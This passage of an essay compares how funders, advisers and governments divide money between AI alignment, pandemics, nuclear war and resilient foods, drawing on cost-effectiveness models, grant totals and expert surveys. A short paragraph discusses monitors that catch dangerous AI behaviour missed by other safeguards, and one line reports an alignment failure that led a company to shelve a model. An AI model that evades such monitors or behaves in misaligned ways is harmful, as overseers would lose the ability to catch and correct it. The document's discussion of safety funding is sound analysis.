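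They didn't vary the inputs for AI, however. Every advantage in the table would shrink to about a tenth if the average AI risk were 50% instead of 5%, or if doubling the safety work prevented 30% of the bad outcomes instead of 3%. With either change, the next dollar would still do more good if spent on food, but the 100 millionth dollar would do more good if spent on AI.

The estimates for nuclear war matter even more. The survey version implies that humanity loses about 0.25% of its long-run potential to nuclear war each year on average, and Sandberg's implies about 0.035%. Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 over a century is about 0.001% a year. With Ord's figure in Sandberg's version, the next dollar for food would do about 4 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety, instead of 100 times, and the 100 millionth dollar for food would do less good. Part of the gap exists because the model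 also counts lasting damage that Ord wouldn't call an existential catastrophe, but that can hardly explain all of it.

The survey is weak evidence because only eight of the 32 researchers responded. Two of the eight were authors of the paper, and four were affiliated with the organisation that promotes resilient foods. Sandberg's version rests on one person's judgement, though the authors say he hadn't seen the other version's inputs.

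Three reviewers evaluated *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research. One found it absurd that about $86 million could prevent some 40% of the damage from a nuclear war. This reviewer also questioned the assumption about doublings, because money spent on inventing a food might achieve nothing until the invention works, in which case the first dollar wouldn't have the 400-fold value that the assumption implies. The authors replied that early research and planning are useful in themselves, but agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low.

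The reviewer also disliked using AI safety as the only comparison, because the model could show that resilient foods were many times better than AI safety even if both were a waste of money. The authors answered that they had chosen AI safety because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and that they wanted more money for resilient foods rather than less for AI safety.

The model is therefore good evidence for spending the first few million dollars on a cheap, neglected defence. It is much weaker evidence for spending the next $100 million on food rather than AI safety, because that conclusion depends on assumptions that vary among experts by a factor of ten or more.

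### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

Rethink Priorities compares a wider range of causes. In May 2026, it launched a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The fund's options for catastrophic risks cover AI safety, nuclear weapons policy and biosecurity.

The organisation objects to putting everything into one cause, because that would require extreme confidence in uncertain judgements about ethics and risk. Its model scores every fund under several worldviews and combines the scores. The worldviews differ, for example, in how much future generations count and how acceptable gambles are.

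According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model then allocates an imaginary budget, $2 million at a time, to whichever funds score best at that point. A fund's score falls as it receives money, at a rate Rethink Priorities estimates separately for each fund, and the fund gets nothing more once its score reaches zero. The procedure is the same as in the AI and pandemics example, except that the curves come from researchers' estimates instead of a formula.

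The published split assumes a budget of $200 million. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* used the same split in its first round, but distributed only a little over $700,000, which is less than one step. Diminishing returns alone can't justify dividing such a small sum unless other donors follow the same plan. Disagreement between worldviews might justify it, because each worldview can influence where the money goes.

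The model is least reliable on the choice between AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities has less confidence in its split among the catastrophic-risk funds than in its other recommendations. It says that small changes in each danger's share of total extinction risk can move large parts of the budget.

The estimates of diminishing returns are rough too. For a campaign to free hens from cages, the researchers found only averages for past spending, so they assumed that the next dollar would do 70% less good than one of those averages. Laura Duffy, who worked on the model, called this "a rough guess". Hen campaigns have much better data than alignment research, where nobody can count the catastrophes prevented.

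An earlier version of the model, from 2023, showed how hard it is to evaluate existential-risk projects this way. Rethink Priorities ran 150,000 simulations of each project. For existential-risk projects with a very long future at stake, the average result was positive in some runs and negative in others, and it stabilized only after billions of simulations. Most of the expected value came from a few extreme cases in which humanity survived and spread through space.

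The average could turn negative because the model allowed projects to backfire. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes a scenario in which a project has a 20% chance of having any effect at all and, if it does, a 55% chance that the effect is good. Suppose that $1 billion spent well would cut existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, and that a backfire would raise it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then

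0.2 × (0.55 × 0.1 − 0.45 × 0.1) = 0.002 points,

or a fiftieth of what success would achieve. If a backfire did only half as much harm, the expected reduction would be more than three times as large. Avoiding harm can therefore improve a project more than increasing its potential benefit.

Clatterbuck tentatively suggests that risk-averse donors should favour protective equipment and air filters over searching for dangerous viruses in the wild. Filters are unlikely to cause a pandemic, and they help even if no extinction-level pandemic comes. In AI, she thinks governance and safety evaluations look less risky than a pause, which might let less careful developers get ahead.

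Clatterbuck notes that some risk-averse donors should give *more* to preventing existential catastrophe because they care most about avoiding the worst outcome. Others mainly want to avoid wasting their money, so they have reason to prefer projects with predictable results. Two donors could therefore agree on every probability and return curve and still divide their money differently.

### What more money and people buy in alignment

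The most important unknown in these models is how much another dollar or researcher reduces the risk from misaligned AI. The resilient-foods model uses a guess that doubling all the work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes, with a range of 0.1% to 10%. Nobody has measured this, and the answer probably depends on which kind of work the money pays for.

Money can buy another layer of defence, such as a program that monitors an AI for dangerous behaviour. A monitor that caught half of the dangerous behaviour missed by other safeguards would halve the remaining risk, so even an imperfect monitor could be worth paying for. The benefit would be smaller if the behaviour that evaded the other safeguards also evaded the monitor. Dung and Mai found that many alignment methods share weaknesses in this way.

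How soon the work produces results also matters. A grant for monitoring could help before companies hand all their AI research over to AI agents, whereas a grant for a complete theory of neural networks probably couldn't. But if most funders preferred work that produces results quickly, the slower work would become more neglected, and a donor who expects superintelligence to take 20 years might do more good by funding it.

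Companies already have reasons to pay for some of this research. OpenAI, for example, lost time and probably sales when an alignment failure led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. An outside donor adds little by paying for repairs a company would make anyway, but might add much more by funding independent tests or research on failures that don't yet affect any product.

AI agents already do most of the work of building new AI at the leading companies. If they can also do alignment research, a donor can fund it by paying for computing power, without waiting years for new researchers to train. Agents may do best on alignment problems that experiments can clearly settle, such as whether a monitor catches a planted fault. They may help less in deciding whether a theory would still hold for a system far more capable than any that exists.

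Cheaper research doesn't necessarily make the next dollar more valuable, because everyone else's money also buys more research. Suppose AI agents let every dollar spent on alignment buy ten times as much research, and each doubling of total research still reduces the risk by the same amount. The field does much more research and the risk falls, but doubling the research still requires doubling the spending. An extra $10 million therefore reduces the risk by exactly as much as it would have without the agents.

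An extra dollar is worth more if returns diminish more slowly than this, for example because cheap experiments open up new lines of research. It is worth less if the field runs short of something money can't quickly buy, such as people who can judge whether the agents' alignment work is right. Training more of those people would then do more good than paying for more agents.

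## How funders, research organisations and governments choose

Several of the main funders and advisers on existential risk now favour AI, but they seldom give the product argument as their reason. They point instead to the size of the risks from AI, how few people work on them and how soon very capable systems might arrive. They also have to consider what their staff can do and what their donors want. MIRI now puts gaining time ahead of alignment research because it expects that research to fail, which is an unusual reason for an organisation to choose its priority.

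### Where one more person should work

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good one more person could do by working on each. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives a top three that it calls "nearly tied":

1. Losing control of advanced AI systems
2. People using AI to concentrate power
3. Engineered pandemics

Great-power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change come next. The guide adds that the right person might do even more good by working on a newer problem, such as the moral status of digital minds.

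Alignment falls under the first problem, so it is at the top of the list, but only just.

In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) says that dangers created by advanced AI are the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It counts AI-enabled biological risks among them, which may be how AI can lead by so much when engineered pandemics nearly tie for first place. The strategy gives five reasons for the focus on AI:

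- By 2040, and possibly much sooner, AI will probably be able to do the most economically valuable mental work.
- Such systems could quickly create dangers that the world isn't ready for, such as coups and new weapons.
- The result could be extinction, or humanity losing the ability to shape its future.
- Only a few thousand people work on the problem.
- Governments and companies are still settling the laws and norms for AI, so people can influence them.

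All of these reasons can hold even if alignment is more likely to succeed than to fail. The guide's author thinks AI researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is too low, but argues only that the risk is large enough to deserve much more research.

By a rough calculation, the product argument would add little. The guide puts spending at about $1 billion on AI alignment and control and $10 billion on catastrophic pandemics. If Ord's estimates of the two risks, 10% and 3.3%, are right, and a 1% increase in funding would remove the same share of either risk, then a dollar for AI would remove about 30 times as much risk as a dollar for pandemics. AI's smaller budget accounts for a factor of ten, and its larger risk for a factor of three. Multiplying the survival probabilities would raise this ratio by only 7%. 80,000 Hours doesn't publish this calculation, but its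 stated reasons are mostly about the two larger factors.

The guide also gives a reason to fund alignment research even if alignment turns out to be impossible. The research would help people find this out sooner and give them stronger grounds for pausing AI.

Work on preconditions is harder to find in the ranking. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that 80,000 Hours removed "meta" problems, including improving institutional decision-making. The organisation still considers them very important, but sees them as ways of solving other problems and found them hard to compare with the rest of the list. The choice is understandable for a list of problems, but it hides the main advantage people claim for better institutions, which is that they help with several problems at once.

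### Why 80,000 Hours narrowed its own work

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but still produced research and advice on many others. In 2025, it decided to put nearly all its new effort into AI. 80,000 Hours (2025) says AGI by 2030 is plausible, people have limited time to influence it before laws and norms are in place, and the organisation didn't have enough staff to cover AI well and keep investigating everything else. It kept its older articles online, but set a much higher bar for new ones on other subjects. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons can still qualify if it would help the arrival of AGI go well.

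One reader objected that short timelines make other work more urgent too. If transformative AI is five years away, the reader argued, the world needs experienced people in nuclear security and biosecurity to do their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast. The reader wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its broad service and start a separate organisation for AI. A staff member replied that work on nuclear and biological risks was still very important, but that the organisation's next efforts would do most good on AI. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours accepted that other areas would become more neglected and invited people to start new projects in them.

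On its list of problems, 80,000 Hours says it hopes most of its readers will aim for one of the top problems, but it doesn't want everyone to work on the first one or two. It expects diminishing returns as more people enter a field, and thinks some people could increase their impact a hundredfold by finding a job that suits them.

80,000 Hours concentrates its own effort while advising its readers to spread out across fields, and both decisions can be right. A small team gives better advice if it learns a few subjects thoroughly, so its returns from concentrating rise at first. Thousands of readers are more likely to run out of good projects if they all choose the same field.

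### How the largest funder divides its money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals.

| Work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
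| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

The first row covers more than alignment research, since it includes fieldbuilding such as training new researchers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts spending on technical AI safety alone at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Neither document gives a separate total for AI policy or for other catastrophic risks such as nuclear war.

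Coefficient gave about $5.60 to this AI work for every dollar it gave to biosecurity in 2024, and about $5.40 in 2025. Both budgets roughly doubled in 2025, so AI funding didn't grow at the expense of biosecurity.

The letter describes the organisation's traditional method as "marginalist". Staff try to divide money so that the next dollar does about as much good in one fund as in any other, and move money if it doesn't. They apply this rule within causes but only sometimes between them. Coefficient also divides its budget among worldviews that differ about what matters most, so it also funds global health and farm animal welfare. In July, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced that Coefficient had committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective ways to save and improve lives.

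Coefficient also supports several approaches within AI, because it has no single theory of how to make AI go well. One team plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the others plan for both earlier and later dates.

Coefficient says it is spending so much more on AI in 2026 mainly because its leaders now expect transformative AI sooner and expect other donors to bring a lot of new money into the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient thinks a dollar they receive today is worth more than one they receive in two years. Soares made a similar point about research that extra people can't speed up, whereas Coefficient's concerns the time it takes to build an organisation.

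In its early years, the AI safety field lacked both researchers and a clear strategy. By early 2025, Coefficient thought technical safety research had enough promising directions and mainly lacked money and people. It now says staff time is the main limit on its own impact.

That shortage is probably one reason for larger grants, since investigating a $50 million grant needn't take 50 times as long as investigating a $1 million one. Coefficient made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million this year. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Yudkowsky warned in 2006 that $100 million for the subject would mostly attract scientists who relabelled their existing work. Coefficient says it still rejects many proposals, including good ones, but the grants are too recent to show whether it has avoided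 this problem.

Some biosecurity funding also addresses risks from AI. In a 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving says AI could make it easier to develop new biological weapons. It wants projects that prevent such threats or improve the response if prevention fails.

Coefficient therefore divides its effort, and spends most of its AI and biosecurity money on AI. Its leaders may also think that alignment is the requirement least likely to be met, but neither document compares survival probabilities. Donors' wishes also matter. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient's money, is eager to give faster.

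Other funders are growing too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists estimates for eleven of them that add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, although the totals may count some money twice. If each doubling of funding achieves the same amount, an extra dollar for AI safety achieves about a third as much in 2026 as it did in 2025. This threefold drop weakens the argument that AI is neglected, but it is much smaller than the factor of 30 in the comparison with pandemics.

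### A smaller fund that asks several people

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.33 million of recommended grants, well above the $10–20 million the fund had planned. Twelve evaluators, including Soares, took part in three groups called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks.

Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. An evaluator might think that a charity's first $100,000 would do twice as much good as its second, and that anything above $300,000 would be wasted. The evaluators discuss and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for how much he wants to rely on each evaluator. A program uses all the curves to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn makes the final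 adjustments.

The fund reports totals by track but not by cause. An outside analyst sorted the 89 recipients into causes by looking at their websites. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Cause | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | 7% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.16 million | 0.5% |
| Everything else | $2.1 million | 6% |

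Most of the money went to AI, even though the process allows for diminishing returns. The curves show returns for each organisation rather than each cause, so if evaluators see dozens of good AI projects, the returns to each can diminish without making a project on nuclear war look better. Evaluators who know AI best may also see more merit in AI projects, though the announcement doesn't show whether this happened.

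The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes resilient foods, got $30,000. In Denkenberger and colleagues' model, the next dollar spent on resilient foods does at least 100 times as much good as one spent on AI safety. The fund's table lists amounts without explaining them. The evaluators may have rejected the model's assumptions, or they may have liked resilient foods but doubted that ALLFED could use more money well.

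The three groups often disagreed. SecureDNA, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, got $1.5 million, nearly all on the Main Track's recommendation. MIRI got $1.6 million, nearly all on the Freedom Track's recommendation, but most of this was a promise to match other donations, so MIRI could receive it only by finding other donors. With a different panel, both organisations might have received much less.

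Tallinn's priorities include restrictions on AI, such as speed limits, off-switches and certification for data centres, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Much of the 86% may therefore go to policy or gaining time rather than alignment research. The AI Policy Institute, for example, got $1.6 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give away $20–40 million in 2026 and to reserve 30% of it for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* says the organisers wanted to support causes that earlier rounds may have missed. They hope human enhancement, especially of intelligence, will help people keep pace with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to make people more intelligent, but so that those people can solve alignment.

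The organisers set these budgets before any evaluator had compared a climate project with an AI project, so the reserved 30% reflects what they and Tallinn value rather than a finding that an extra dollar would do equal good in every cause. The main round divides effort according to marginal returns, and the result is close to putting AI first.

### How governments rank risks

Governments have to prepare for floods and power cuts as well as for extinction, so they need a way to compare very different dangers. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, recommends ranking risks by likelihood multiplied by impact. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that organisations should then divide their effort in proportion to the harm they expect from each risk.

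For Britain's National Risk Register, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each danger and place it on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The 2023 edition gave a pandemic a 5–25% chance of happening within five years and the highest level of impact. It left AI off the grid and treated it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that can make various emergencies more likely.

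The highest level of impact began at about 1,000 deaths in Britain, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed everybody. This is reasonable for planning ambulances and hospital beds, but it hides the difference that matters most to people who work on existential risk.

The grid also doesn't show the chance of getting through every danger on it. Suppose it listed ten independent disasters, each with a 4% chance of happening within five years. None would look very likely, but the chance that at least one would happen is

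1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%.

If any one of the ten disasters would end civilisation, the chance of surviving them all would be 66%. But the right order for dealing with them would hardly change, because at these probabilities a percentage point of risk removed from one disaster is worth at most 4% more than a point removed from another. The grid's omission of costs matters far more, because without them a government can't tell which risk it could reduce most cheaply.

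The register leaves out links between risks as well, such as the extra harm that a cyberattack on hospitals would do during a pandemic.

The United States' Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 comes closer to addressing the chance of surviving all threats combined. It requires the government to assess dangers that could cause human extinction or set back civilisation worldwide. It calls for experts' estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years and separate estimates for the most worrying threats. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published an assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, covering AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

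The Act doesn't specify how to divide money among these threats, and an estimate of the total risk wouldn't settle that. The Act does require plans for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, which favours preparations that work for several disasters, such as emergency food and water. The British register has a similar effect, since hospitals and councils can use the same emergency plans for many of the dangers it lists. In practice, both do more for the preconditions of alignment research than for alignment itself, although neither gives alignment research as a reason.

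### What 272 experts said about AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an expert survey from June 2026, has the same strengths and gaps as a risk register but covers only AI. It asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over the next five years. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

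Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk in their own field. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under the first assumption.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with practical measures |
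|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order of the five means little because their average severity scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical measures, five of the 24 still had more than a 10% chance, including environmental harm and unemployment, and all 24 had at least a 5% chance.

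Misalignment wasn't among the five most severe risks. Experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures and 9% with them. Because the categories overlap, these estimates don't show that the experts thought alignment would probably succeed. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from misaligned systems, and competition could lead a company to release one.

These percentages are much higher than most estimates of extinction because the threshold is far lower. A million deaths would count as a catastrophe, as would a loss of over $100 billion or comparable damage to something like democracy. COVID-19 probably killed more than 20 million people, over twenty times the threshold for deaths. The paper compares its results with tournament forecasts of 0.01–0.35% for disasters that would kill around 800 million people by 2030.

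As in other surveys about AI, selection may also have raised the estimates, because some experts volunteered and all of them rated only risks in their own specialities. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

The researchers didn't ask how likely it is that at least one of the 24 catastrophes will happen. If each still had a 5% chance after practical measures were taken, and the catastrophes were independent, that probability would be about 71%. If they all tended to happen together, it could be as low as 12%, the highest figure for any single risk. A government therefore can't learn from the survey whether it faces many separate dangers or a few that appear under several names.

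Experts thought that developers of general-purpose AI and governments were most responsible for reducing the risks, while users and the public were most vulnerable to them. A company that slows down to be careful bears the disadvantage itself, but other people get most of the benefit. This supports the view that alignment research needs institutions that can make companies use it.

Comparing the two scenarios gives some indication of which risks people could reduce. Experts estimated that practical measures would cut the risk from competition by more than half, compared with about 44% for dangerous capabilities and 39% for concentration of power. But they didn't specify the measures or their costs, and each expert may have imagined different measures. The researchers suggest another Delphi study to rate possible measures for effectiveness and tractability. Combined with cost estimates, those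 ratings could help funders judge how much risk their next million dollars would remove.
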